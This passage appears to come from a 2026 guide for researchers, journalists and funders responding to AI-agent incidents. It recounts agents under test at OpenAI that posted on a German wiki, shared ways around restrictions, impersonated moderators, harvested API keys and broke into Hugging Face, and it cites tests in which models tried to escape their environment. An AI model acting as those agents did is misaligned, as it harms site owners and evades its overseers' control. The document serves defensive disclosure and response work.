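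That refusal probably did little harm, because the posts on DseWiki had stopped two months earlier. But the researchers could not be sure that the agents were inactive elsewhere, and Cable and colleagues found similar activity as late as 16 September. It would be better for researchers to immediately send the developer the names, addresses and times it needs to find the agents, and withhold only their conclusions until publication. If they don't know whose agents they have found, they can send the same list to every large developer and ask each to search its logs.

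Researchers should tell affected sites at the same time, since those sites may need to replace credentials or close a flaw. Many large organisations list a security contact in a standard file on their website called security.txt, but small sites rarely do. Reuters got no reply from the owners of the obscure sites it contacted. When owners don't reply, researchers should contact the hosting company next.

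### Neutral bodies and channels for AI flaws

A researcher who fears a lawsuit, can't reach the right person or has to notify many companies can ask a neutral body to pass on the report. The best-known is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this for software flaws since 1988. It contacts the makers and normally publishes 45 days later, whether or not they have a fix. It also handles AI flaws, and in April 2025 it published a notice about a weakness that affected chatbots from several developers. Many countries have a national response team that does similar work and may be easier to reach in the local language.

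The AI Act gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a serious incident to the EU's AI Office, and two days for the most severe, according to Nolan. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident but would not say when. The AI Office also opened a confidential channel in November 2025 for anyone who suspects a breach of the Act. These channels help with enforcement, but even a two-day deadline is slow for an emergency, given that the agents spent only about two and a half days inside Hugging Face.

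Other services mainly keep records. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm, and MITRE, an American non-profit, runs a scheme for companies to share anonymised accounts of incidents. Both help researchers recognise patterns later, but neither is designed to contact a cloud company urgently during an incident.

Developers accept reports of security flaws, and some pay for them. OpenAI also now publishes more about its own models. After the wiki report, it complained that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*). On 16 September it released a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of concerning behaviour. These were the first reports under the framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Such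 reports would help outside researchers most if they listed the affected sites and dates, so that site owners could check for themselves.

Researchers lack a round-the-clock desk that takes reports about agents of unknown origin and already has contacts at every large developer and cloud company. In 2025 a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed a centre that would pass reports of AI flaws to every affected developer. The CERT Coordination Center seems well placed to take on the work because many companies already trust it, but it would need more staff and a much faster procedure than the one it uses for software flaws.

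### WannaCry and Conficker

The WannaCry outbreak, which came before the age of AI agents, shows how much researchers can do when an attack has a weak point. Marcus Hutchins halted most of its spread by registering a domain for about $11, a little over seven hours after the outbreak began on the morning of 12 May 2017.

Hutchins had not known that registering the domain would stop WannaCry. He regularly registered domains that malware used so that he could count the infected machines. By then, WannaCry had already reached computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, and registering the domain could not decrypt the files it had encrypted. New versions appeared within days, and another researcher had to register a different domain that one of them used.

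Conficker took much longer to control. The worm began spreading in November 2008. It used a formula to generate 250 domain names a day, and its creators could send it commands by registering any of them. Researchers worked out the formula and registered the names first. In February 2009, nearly three months after the worm appeared, they announced a joint effort with Microsoft, ICANN and several domain registries, later known as the Conficker Working Group.

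The authors responded in March with a version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, across more than 100 country endings. The group had about four weeks to persuade registries around the world to block them. Each infected machine would try 500 of the names a day, so if the group missed one name, 1 percent of the machines would try it that day, or 50,000 machines if five million were infected. If the group missed one name every day for a month, about 26 percent of the machines would reach the authors at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰).

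The group blocked enough domain names to keep the worm's authors from using them to regain control of most of the machines. But infected machines could also pass updates directly to one another, and in April some received new malware that way. The group had no good way to clean computers whose owners didn't know they were infected, and nearly a million still carried the worm six years later.

Swarmchasers formed within days, while the Conficker group took months. But the volunteers in Swarmchasers in 2026 could mostly only read what the agents had posted, whereas the Conficker group included registries that could block a domain. A group for AI emergencies would need both speed and the power to intervene, with cloud companies and developers among its members before the first alert.

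### Whether an AI-driven attack would have a weak point

Malware like WannaCry does the same thing every time, so one domain could stop it almost everywhere. An AI agent can try something else, as the agents on DseWiki did when the deletions began. Defenders are therefore unlikely to stop every copy of an agent by taking down one domain or page.

Agents still need computers to run on, and in the 2026 cases the operator controlled those computers, so stopping the runs would have ended the posts everywhere at once. Cable and colleagues found that one type of suspicious request to the scanning service collapsed on the same day as activity on the wiki, which suggests that someone had stopped a common source. If a criminal ran an open-weight model on private hardware, defenders would have no comparable way to stop it.

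A less obvious weakness is that copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas. Nobody knows for certain how so many agents ended up on the same wiki. Willison suggests they may have learned where to go in training. A reader on LessWrong thinks each agent searched for a suitable site and reached DseWiki early because it came near the top of the same list. Kimi K3, a model from another company, also pointed the researchers towards the right software, which makes the second explanation plausible.

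If that is right, researchers could ask several models in advance where they would leave messages for other agents, and watch the places they name most often. Researchers predicted Conficker's domains in a similar way, but much more exactly, because they had a formula that gave a complete list rather than likely guesses. An agent that expected to be watched could choose a place at random or use a private account. Still, the method would take little effort and might have found the wiki in May.

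### What an investigation can damage

Evidence is most often lost when someone cleans up, usually with good intentions. A moderator should export the pages and the edit history before deleting anything. Outsiders can also save public pages, as participants in the same LessWrong discussion urged after the wiki report. They shouldn't log in with a password they find on those pages, because that would usually be a crime.

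Agents may also be reading the site under investigation. On DseWiki they tracked deletions and impersonated moderators, so investigators should have contacted the real moderator by telephone or through a known email address. Watching quietly for a few hours may show what the agents plan and which other sites they use. This is justified only while the posts do little harm. If agents are exchanging stolen passwords or planning an attack, closing the board quickly matters more than learning about them.

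Publishing raw logs can create new victims. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes agents that collected exposed API keys and used them to query an FBI crime-statistics site. One user's key ended up in a public log at Vanderbilt University. Anyone who downloads such a log could use the keys in it, so researchers should remove the keys before releasing it and tell their owners.

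Instructions need the same care, because other agents could learn working tricks from a published report. The wiki posts included working ways around restrictions, and on one occasion a second agent reported using a trick 14 minutes after the first had posted it. Judging by the LessWrong discussion, the researchers blocked requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers, but that block doesn't cover copies on other sites. The names, dates and web addresses let volunteers find more sites within hours. Researchers can publish those details at once and hold back the working tricks until the affected companies have fixed them.

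## Journalists: verifying and publishing

The researchers who traced OpenAI's agents to the German wiki could show what the agents had posted, but not that the company had known for weeks, which became public only because unnamed sources told Reuters.

Journalists can't stop an agent or repair a flaw, but within days their work can warn people who are able to protect themselves, bring in new witnesses, and put pressure on a company or government that has stayed silent. Sometimes a reporter's questions have an effect before the story runs. Brian Krebs's evidence about McColo led an internet provider to look into the company and disconnect it within an hour. In September 2026, after Reuters asked the University of Toronto about agents using its link-shortening service, the university said it was looking into the matter (Satter and Seetharaman, *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites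 for unauthorized comms*).

### From tip to correction

When a tip arrives, the reporter should first find out whether the harm is still happening. If it is, they should call whoever can stop it, such as the cloud company or the site's owner, without waiting to publish the story. They should also ask how the source knows about the harm, and move the conversation off any device or chat service that the source's employer controls.

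The next step is to authenticate the documents. Screenshots are easy to fake, so the reporter needs the original files. The sender's mail server adds a DKIM signature to most emails, and the signature stops matching if anyone alters the text. It shows which organisation's server sent the message but not who wrote it, so an AI agent that had taken over the account could send messages with valid signatures. The best way to check a lab's logs is to compare them with records the lab doesn't hold, such as a victim's server logs.

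Usernames need checking too. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes the researchers' finding that agents on the German wiki copied an administrator's username but replaced one letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. A reader would miss the change, but a program that lists character codes would catch it.

Reporters should show independent experts the raw material and ask them for innocent explanations as well as alarming ones. Reuters showed some of the agents' messages to Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University, and quoted Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London, who called the agents' tampering with the site a hacking attempt. It helps if the experts don't depend on the lab. The AI researcher David Krueger told Nolan that groups such as METR have access entirely at OpenAI's discretion and want to stay on good terms with the company.

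The reporter then gives the company a chance to comment. Reuters refused to give OpenAI the full report, but by the day before publication OpenAI had analysed enough of the material to dispute Olejnik's description. During a live attack, an hour or two is a reasonable deadline if the questions are specific. The reporter also has to decide what to leave out, usually working attack methods, live credentials and details that could identify a source.

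A newsroom that already knows whom to call could probably do all this in a working day. The story should open with what readers can do to protect themselves, and any correction should go out through the same channels as the original.

Retelling a story can also introduce errors. Nolan wrote that unnamed OpenAI employees had told Reuters that executives pressured them to keep quiet. Seetharaman and Satter had reported more narrowly that efforts to widen an internal investigation met resistance from others at the company, including legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged the investigation.

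### What followed the Reuters report

Reuters published its story on 4 September, the same day as the researchers' own report.

| Date | What happened | Did the coverage cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the incident | Almost certainly |
| 5 September | OpenAI promises a disclosure framework | Probably, at least the timing |
| By 7 September | A congressman promises hearings | Yes |
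| By 7 September | The EU has a report from OpenAI | Unknown |
| By 9 September | Investigators bring more sites to Reuters | Largely, together with the researchers' data |
| 10 September | Two senators demand information | Probably not |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes the framework | Probably brought it forward |

The evidence that the story had an effect is strongest for OpenAI's acknowledgement. The company had kept quiet for weeks, then confirmed the incident a day after the story appeared. *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’ and need for more transparency* (Satter, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't answer when Reuters asked why it had waited. Representative Pat Ryan pointed out that, after the Hugging Face attack, he and a colleague had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer. The researchers' report might have forced an acknowledgement without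 Reuters, but it could not have shown that officials already knew.

It is harder to say what prompted the framework. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's 5 September post as saying it was already "working on a framework", so some of the work may have started earlier. The European Commission won't say when it received OpenAI's report on the wiki, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it before or after the story. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, notes that the EU code OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into either category. With such gaps in the rules, the public may hear of a case like this only through the press.

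The senators made their demands six days after the story but gave other reasons for them. Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and "other incidents", and Chris Van Hollen, who also cited Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) links the timing to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had publicly resigned from Anthropic that week over safety. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hawley sent 16 questions, due on 1 October, and said OpenAI had been reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour. The wiki story may have added to the pressure, but Hawley had enough reason to act without it.

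New witnesses came forward quickly. By 9 September Reuters had reviewed findings from six sets of investigators, three of which had shared theirs privately. But publicity didn't lead OpenAI to contact everyone affected. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, told Reuters five days after the first story that he had not heard from the company.

The framework's deadlines are also slow for an emergency. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties will take longer. Outsiders most need a warning in these complex cases, and the German wiki would presumably have been one of them. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, which matters more to outsiders than the deadlines.

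### What followed the Axios report

In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, Mills (2026) reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The cases included failed attempts, and some came from tests designed to make models misbehave.

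Mills did not say how many caused harm. Her sources said only that most "are not known to have caused real-world harm". With a total that large, there could be a handful of harmful cases or thousands, and the continuing investigations could uncover more.

The total is less surprising given how many tests the companies run. In one set of Anthropic's experiments, where a model could solve the task only by leaving its closed test environment, it tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs. At that rate, about 1.3 million runs would produce 20,000 attempts. Mills's sources put the number of test runs at hundreds of thousands or more per company. Most tests aren't designed this way, so the true rate probably varies widely. A count of incidents is hard to interpret without the number of runs, a definition of "incident" and a separate figure for events outside the companies.

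The story's effects are also hard to isolate. It included OpenAI's announcement that it was pausing training of its most capable models, so the story can't have caused the pause. Coverage earlier that week might have contributed, since it reported that OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) described new calls for government action the next day, but politicians had been making similar calls for weeks.

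### "Rogue" and other misleading words

Techdirt objects that "rogue" treats software like a person and obscures the important issues. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), a security executive attributes the summer's incidents to "preventable security mistakes" rather than "autonomous rebellion". Even writers who agree use the word, as Hof (2026) does in *More agents go rogue*, which argues that the problem is people failing to take charge.

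The word is useful because it quickly conveys that no person ordered the attack, but it doesn't identify who was running the agents, which a victim needs to know to get them stopped. "AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face" is almost as short and names the company that can act.

"Hacking" and "incident" can mislead too. The first Reuters story quoted Olejnik's view that the agents had attempted a hack, while the second described the wider activity as falling short of hacking and "closer to spam". Readers can judge better if the reporter says what the agents did, such as editing pages or stealing passwords.

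### What protects a source inside a lab

An employee at an AI developer may know about an emergency before anyone outside the company. The law protects some employees who speak up, but mostly when they go to the authorities.

| Law | Whom it protects | Whom they may tell | How quickly it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Staff of frontier AI developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, certain people inside the company | Monthly updates on anonymous internal reports at large developers; a court can block retaliation, probably after weeks |
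| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees who reasonably suspect lawbreaking | Government agencies, managers | Through a lawsuit |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former staff, contractors and job applicants | The employer, the authorities and, in some cases, the public | Acknowledgement within seven days, feedback usually within three months |
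| US securities law | People who report suspected securities violations | The Securities and Exchange Commission | Often years |

SB 53 protects employees only if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". The Act defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. An engineer who noticed agents posting on a wiki would probably not meet the second test. The older Labor Code section might protect the engineer if they suspected a computer crime. Neither law protects an employee for talking to a reporter.

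EU law protects whistleblowers who go public if an earlier report to the authorities brought no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public, such as an emergency. This is the only protection in the table designed for situations in which hours matter, but an employee in San Francisco probably could not use it against an American employer.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would specifically protect AI workers under federal law, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. It also mainly covers reports to officials and employers. OpenAI's new framework lets any employee flag an incident. Employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leadership, but an appeal does not help if senior leadership is the obstacle.

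A company may easily identify a source, since few people may know about an incident and the company can check who opened a file. Verifying a document can also expose its source. In 2017 The Intercept showed the US government a copy of a secret document to confirm that it was genuine. The National Security Agency found that six people had printed it and that one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the outlet. The FBI arrested her before the story appeared. When seeking comment, reporters should describe a document's contents without sending a copy, and leave out details that only a few people could know.

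Press coverage can also improve the protections. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Within a week OpenAI was releasing former employees from those terms. Piper had obtained the agreements themselves, which made the story hard to deny.

### Holding a story for a few hours

A company or software maintainer may ask a reporter to delay a story about a flaw until a fix is ready. The argument for agreeing is that publication tells new attackers where to look before anyone can repair the flaw. When news of the PHP flaws leaked, that gap lasted about 22 hours. Waiting a few hours does readers little harm if nobody has used the flaw and readers could do nothing about it anyway.

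The argument against waiting to publish is that readers stay exposed to attackers who already know about the flaw. Suppose attackers are breaking into *r* machines an hour. Publishing lets a share *p* of owners protect themselves, but it also attracts more attackers, which multiplies the rate by *m*. The new rate is *m*(1 − *p*)*r*, so publishing at once is better when *m*(1 − *p*) is less than 1. If half the owners can protect themselves, for example by switching something off, waiting is better only if publicity would more than double the number of attacks. If nobody is attacking yet, every attack that publicity brings is an extra one, so waiting is usually right.

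A reporter can often keep *m* low by publishing the warning without the technical details, but experts can sometimes guess the rest. In January 2018 The Register reported a serious flaw in Intel processors a week before the planned announcement, using public clues that included changes to Linux. Other researchers soon had working attacks. The companies and researchers involved moved their announcement up to the next day, and Microsoft released an emergency update. Early publication added to the risk but also sped up the response.

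Short delays can also become long ones. The *New York Times* held its report on warrantless wiretapping for about a year after the White House argued that it would damage national security, and published it in December 2005. An editor should agree to wait only if the person asking is working on the fix and says when it will be ready. A company that wants more time to prepare its statement has a much weaker case for delay. The agreement should end automatically at the stated time, or earlier if attacks begin or the news gets out.

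### The fear of panic

Disaster research gives little support to the fear of panic that sometimes leads officials to hold back warnings. The sociologist Lee Clarke reviewed about five decades of studies in 2002 and concluded that people in disasters rarely lose control and often help one another, including strangers. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming missile. Many people were terrified, but they mostly looked for confirmation, contacted relatives and sought shelter. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because it had no message ready.

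A more realistic danger is that too many people take a sensible precaution at once. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. That advice covered about 3,400 people, but roughly 144,000 left. Officials had given conflicting accounts, so many families reasonably decided not to rely on them.

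News reports can start a bank run. On 13 September 2007, the BBC revealed that the British bank Northern Rock had asked for emergency support. Customers withdrew about £1 billion the next day, and the queues ended only after the government guaranteed their deposits on 17 September. Each customer was acting rationally, because a bank can run out of cash when many people withdraw at once. A report that AI agents had entered a bank's systems could have the same effect even if the money was safe. Reporters should contact the regulator before publishing such a story, and say in its first lines which services are affected and which still work.

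Most of this research concerns dangers people can see or feel, but an attack by AI agents would usually be invisible. Three Mile Island is a better guide than an earthquake because radiation is invisible too. People also tend to check a warning with someone else before acting on it. Journalists can shorten this delay by naming the source of the warning and linking to a second organisation that confirms it.

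### Forged evidence and lost communications

On 22 May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably AI-generated, spread on social media, and US share prices dipped briefly. The local fire department denied the story within about half an hour. A call to the fire department before sharing the picture would have settled the matter.

An AI agent or its operator might forge a memo in which a lab admits losing control. A forged statement that the danger is over could do more harm, because people would stop protecting themselves. Reporters should confirm an all-clear as carefully as a warning, by calling the supposed source at a number they already had. A familiar voice on an incoming call no longer proves who is calling, because software can imitate a voice from a short recording.

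Attackers can also publish false reports under a news organisation's own name. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced explosions at the White House. US shares fell by about 1 percent and recovered within minutes, once the agency denied the report through other channels. An outlet needs a second channel that readers already know about and that uses different passwords from the first.

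Ordinary communications may fail altogether. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, mobile networks failed in many areas and people gathered around battery-powered radios for news. The BBC limited access to its websites during the PHP emergency in October 2026. Newsrooms should keep phone numbers on paper, agree on a place to meet, and arrange for a radio station with its own generator to read out their reports. They should be careful about contacting staff at an attacked organization online. The agents that attacked Hugging Face held credentials for its internal messaging, so an intruder might read a reporter's questions before the staff do.

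## Funders: getting money out in days

A foundation or wealthy donor can help in an emergency only if the money arrives while the work is still going on, and ordinary grants take months.

### What money can and can't buy in a week

Forensic firms bill by the hour and can often start within a day or two. At, say, $400 an hour, three investigators working twelve-hour days for a week would cost about $100,000. Computing time is much cheaper. Eight AI chips rented at $3 an hour each cost about $4,000 a week and could probably run a compressed open-weight model of the kind Hugging Face used for its analysis.

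Many maintainers have day jobs, so a grant might compensate an employer for releasing one of them for two weeks. The money can also pay for someone to sort incoming reports while the maintainer writes the fix, since few other people know the code well enough to write it.

A researcher may need a lawyer who can tell them the same afternoon whether a planned step would be a crime, and who can defend them later if someone sues. New phones and accounts that the intruder has never touched cost a few thousand dollars. Software can translate a warning to a foreign hosting company in seconds, so money for translation is better spent on a fluent speaker who can phone the company's staff.

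Money can't produce trained people in a week. It also can't settle a disagreement like the one that held up PHP's fix from 2024. And it gives nobody authority over someone else's systems, so a grant can't make a cloud company suspend a customer, and it can't make a researcher's login to those systems lawful.

### Where the time goes in a grant

| Step | What takes time in an emergency | What a funder can settle beforehand |
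|---|---|---|
| Finding the recipient | Learning who is working on the problem | A list of people who have agreed to take a call |
| Checking it | Identity, legal status, sanctions lists, bank details | Nearly all of it, with a quick recheck on the day |
| Approval | Reaching board members | One or two named people who may spend up to a fixed sum |
| Legal agreement | Negotiating reports, liability and ownership of results | A signed agreement that leaves only the task and amount blank |
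| Transfer | Weekends, holidays and foreign banks | A tested account, or money the recipient already holds |

Grant money can arrive long after the decision. One applicant to a scheme that advertised fast grants had an answer within a week but was still waiting for the cheque two months later. Weekends also delay bank wires. The agents broke into Hugging Face on a Saturday and the company cut them off on Monday, the earliest that a wire ordered on Saturday would normally have arrived. Instant-payment services run all weekend, if both banks take part.

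Haste also helps fraudsters, who could pose as a well-known maintainer asking for help. A funder can limit the loss by sending $10,000 on the first night and the rest after full checks.

### Fast Grants and the Start Fund

Fast Grants, founded by the economist Tyler Cowen, the technology executive Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu, paid for COVID-19 research in 2020. The founders wrote in the online magazine Future (2021) that they launched it about ten days after having the idea and received 4,000 serious applications within a week.

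The Start Fund pays for responses to small and medium-sized humanitarian crises that attract little other money. It belongs to the Start Network, a group of more than 80 aid organisations, and several European governments support it. A member raises an alert, and local committees choose projects within 72 hours, according to the *Start Fund* page of Acted, one of the charities involved.

| | Fast Grants | Start Fund |
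|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Heads of laboratories already studying COVID-19 | Start Network members |
| Promised time to a decision | 48 hours | 72 hours from the alert |
| Achieved time | 48 hours in the first round, up to two weeks later on | No figure |
| Promised time to payment | A few days after the decision | No figure |
| Amounts | Over $50 million raised, more than 260 grants | No total, but one US foundation gave $500,000 in 2023 |

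Fast Grants was quick partly because its reviewers spent very little time on most applications. Twenty reviewers spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours each on more than 6,000 applications, an average of four to eight minutes per application. Every funded project had at least three reviewers, so many rejected applications must have received less time than that average. The reviewers didn't have to agree, because the founders wanted projects that one or two people thought very worthwhile.

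An AI emergency fund could copy that rule on disagreement. But a few minutes is not enough time to check whether a stranger who offers to help a hacked company is genuine. Fast Grants mostly avoided this problem by paying heads of laboratories, whose universities could vouch for them.

The Start Fund pays only members of its own network, so a committee can spend its 72 hours choosing a project. *Manual del Start Fund* (2024), the Spanish edition of Start Network's handbook, already contains rules on fraud, sanctions, terrorist financing and money laundering. A members-only fund would work less well in an AI emergency if the most useful person were an outsider like Demir, the student who warned myNetwork. The fund would need to let a member pay that person on its behalf.

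The evidence on results is thin for both schemes. In a survey of Fast Grants recipients, 64 percent said their work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32 percent said it had sped the work up by a few months. Recipients have reason to overstate a grant's effect, and the founders suspect that most would have found the money eventually. Their best guess is that some important work happened about six months sooner. They concede that the programme did not change when vaccines arrived. Very few of the drug trials they paid for took place, mainly because university review boards were slow to approve them.

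The Start Fund's handbook provides for project evaluations and reports. Start Network's *SF & DRC Hub Protocol* (2024) reviewed a pilot decision process in the Democratic Republic of Congo by consulting committee members, the fund's staff, and agencies that had raised alerts or won funding. These groups are well placed to judge whether the process was workable, but less well placed to judge whether the aid helped.

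### How a US foundation can pay quickly

Many large American donors give through a private foundation, and tax law restricts whom a foundation may pay. A foundation that breaks these rules owes a tax of 20 percent of the payment, and a manager who knowingly approved it may owe 5 percent, so the foundation's lawyers have good reason to be slow.

| Recipient | Usually the quickest route | Main condition |
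|---|---|---|
| An individual | A contract for services | The work serves the foundation's charitable purpose, at a fair price |
| An individual doing their own research | A grant | The tax authority has approved the foundation's selection procedures in advance |
| A foreign group | A grant under "expenditure responsibility" | The foundation checks the group, signs an agreement limiting how it uses the money, and collects reports |
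| A company | A contract for services | The public, not the company's owners, must be the main beneficiary |
| A group with no legal status | A grant through a fiscal sponsor | The sponsor keeps control of the money |

A foundation needs to seek the tax authority's approval for its procedures before an emergency starts. It may treat them as approved if it has heard no objection after 45 days, but that is far too long to wait during an emergency.

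A foundation can instead establish that a foreign group is equivalent to an American public charity. This typically takes weeks of paperwork but makes later grants simpler. Expenditure responsibility is more likely to be possible within days, if the group replies promptly.

Manifund's *Find funding, fast* points out that US charities can buy services from companies and invest in them. A foundation could therefore hire a forensic firm to help an open-source project. It would struggle to justify paying for clean-up at a company like Hugging Face, which can pay for its own, but it could pay the forensic firm to look for other victims and warn them.

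A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that accepts a grant and uses it for a project that has no charitable status of its own. The sponsor must make its own decisions about the money, because a foundation can't use a sponsor just to pass money to someone it could not pay directly. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University did a similar job for Fast Grants, with an overhead of less than 3 percent. It could start quickly because it already ran another rapid grants programme. In Britain, Save the Children has signed grants and held money for the Start funds, according to an abridged Start Network annual report.

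An advance funding agreement lets a funder complete most of the steps before an emergency. The Hilton Foundation's *Start Network* page records a $500,000 grant in September 2023, which gave the Start Fund a year to distribute the money to local and national organisations in emergencies. The foundation could make its checks once, and the fund could then respond to each crisis without going back to the foundation.

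A similar agreement for AI emergencies would need to specify who may release money, how much, and on what evidence. If funders had needed the developer to confirm the incident, they could not have released any money in July until OpenAI published its role on the 21st, eight days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. A written request from the victim or a maintainer, backed by one independent expert, would be a better trigger. The agreement should also specify what happens to unspent money, so that the host charity isn't tempted to declare an emergency just to spend it before the year ends.

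### Little money is set aside for AI emergencies

No fund dedicated to AI emergencies seems to have opened since the summer of 2026, though donors may have made private arrangements. The nearest equivalent is a proposal made before the attacks by Sentinel, a small non-profit that watches for events that could become global catastrophes. rai and NunoSempere (2025), in *Sentinel*, asked donors for a $100,000 fund that the group could spend within 24 hours, held partly in stablecoins in case a bank wire was too slow. The money would have paid for travel, equipment, rented facilities, and contractors such as translators and technical specialists.

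They also wanted $150,000 a year for a head of emergency response, and $130,000 for an alert system that would record what each volunteer could do. In November 2025 none of this had funding. A year earlier, Sentinel had described an emergency response team as one of its two parts, but it had since cut back that work for lack of money. Even the full $100,000 would pay for only about a week of work by the three investigators priced above.

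Most other AI funds have different purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which several large developers support, has awarded research grants in rounds. EA Funds is launching a transformative AI fund that is meant to be fast, but it is for early-stage projects. In September, Humanity AI (2026) offered $10 million for community-led work on education, labour and the arts. A responder might try BlueDot's Rapid Grants or AISTOF, two quick funders that Manifund recommends, though neither is an emergency service.

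Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a grant that comes closer. Founders Pledge gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit that runs coordination groups for about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity. When Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model, dozens of organisations each worked out a response alone, and some of their public messages contradicted one another. The groups let their members respond together, but most members presumably have no servers to isolate or code to patch.

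There are better examples outside AI. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, has run a round-the-clock helpline since 2013 for activists and journalists under digital attack, and aims to reply within two hours. Paid staff work in shifts and can start on a case before anyone has filled in a form.

### How incident-response playbooks came third

Funders who would rather pay for preparation could fund incident-response frameworks and playbooks, which set out in advance who does what. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a field-wide agenda, ranks them third for cost-effectiveness.

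At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society scored projects for importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts scored the effort each would take, and researchers counted the existing projects with the same aim. The formula was:

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing projects + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project, which shares the credit equally with those already under way. "Effort" covers difficulty and coordination as well as money, so a funder can't tell from the score how much a dollar would achieve.

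Playbooks did well because the experts thought they would take little effort and the researchers found few existing projects. Their importance score was 11.5, the second lowest of the 20 projects for which Gekker and colleagues give full scores, compared with 46.9 for a national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies. Playbooks came fourth on the raw cost-effectiveness scores but third in the published list, because that list leaves out auditing, which appears only in the ranking by importance.

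The ranking is also sensitive to individual judgements, as Gekker and colleagues acknowledge, because their panels were small. Before averaging, they converted the marks from 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one 5 counts as much as ten 4s. The published average and spread for playbooks fit a panel of twelve in which one person gave a 5, three gave a 4 and eight gave a 3. If that person had given a 4, the importance score would have been 4.0 and the cost-effectiveness score would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.35, outside the top ten.

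The events of July are a better reason to pay for playbooks, because a tested plan for paging someone would have addressed the main delay at Hugging Face. Gekker and colleagues advise reviewing existing work before starting new work, and say that playbooks need testing in practice. Funders might do the most good by paying for a playbook that a two-person software project could follow.

### Whether money matters in the first hours

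Nobody in the main cases of 2026 seems to have been waiting for a grant during an attack. The moderator of the German wiki needed to know whom to email, and PHP's maintainers needed to agree on a fix. Fast Grants' quickest decisions took 48 hours, almost as long as the agents spent inside Hugging Face, so a new grant will almost always come too late to help in the first hours.

But who is available in those hours depends partly on earlier spending. The PHP Foundation already existed to pay developers when the August reports arrived. Redwood Research, one of the two groups OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents, runs on a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Redwood's investigation didn't shorten the attack, so it is better evidence that standing funds make a quick investigation possible than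 that they help with containment.

For containment, a funder could pay a forensic firm a retainer, an annual fee that guarantees a quick response. Suppose the retainer costs $50,000 a year and a small software project has a 2 percent chance of needing it in any year. A project that buys its own retainer would pay $2.5 million per expected use. If 50 such projects share one, they will need it once a year on average, which brings the cost down to $50,000 per expected use. The chance that at least one of them needs it in a given year is about 64 percent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Few small projects would buy a retainer alone, so a funder is well placed to arrange a shared one. But a flaw in widely used software could make all 50 call on the same night, so the contract would have to specify whom the firm helps first.

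A cash reserve becomes more useful after the first few days. PHP's fix came ten weeks after the August reports, and Hugging Face had to rebuild a third of its infrastructure. A volunteer project facing that much work could run out of people long before the danger passed.

Far more money may soon be available for this work. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Coefficient Giving's chief executive predicts that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving if those listings go ahead. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI would then depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. A serious AI emergency could cut their share prices just when responders needed the money, so an emergency reserve should be held in cash.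 Its donors should also have no say over which company's agents the recipients investigate.

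## Deciding on thin evidence, alone or together

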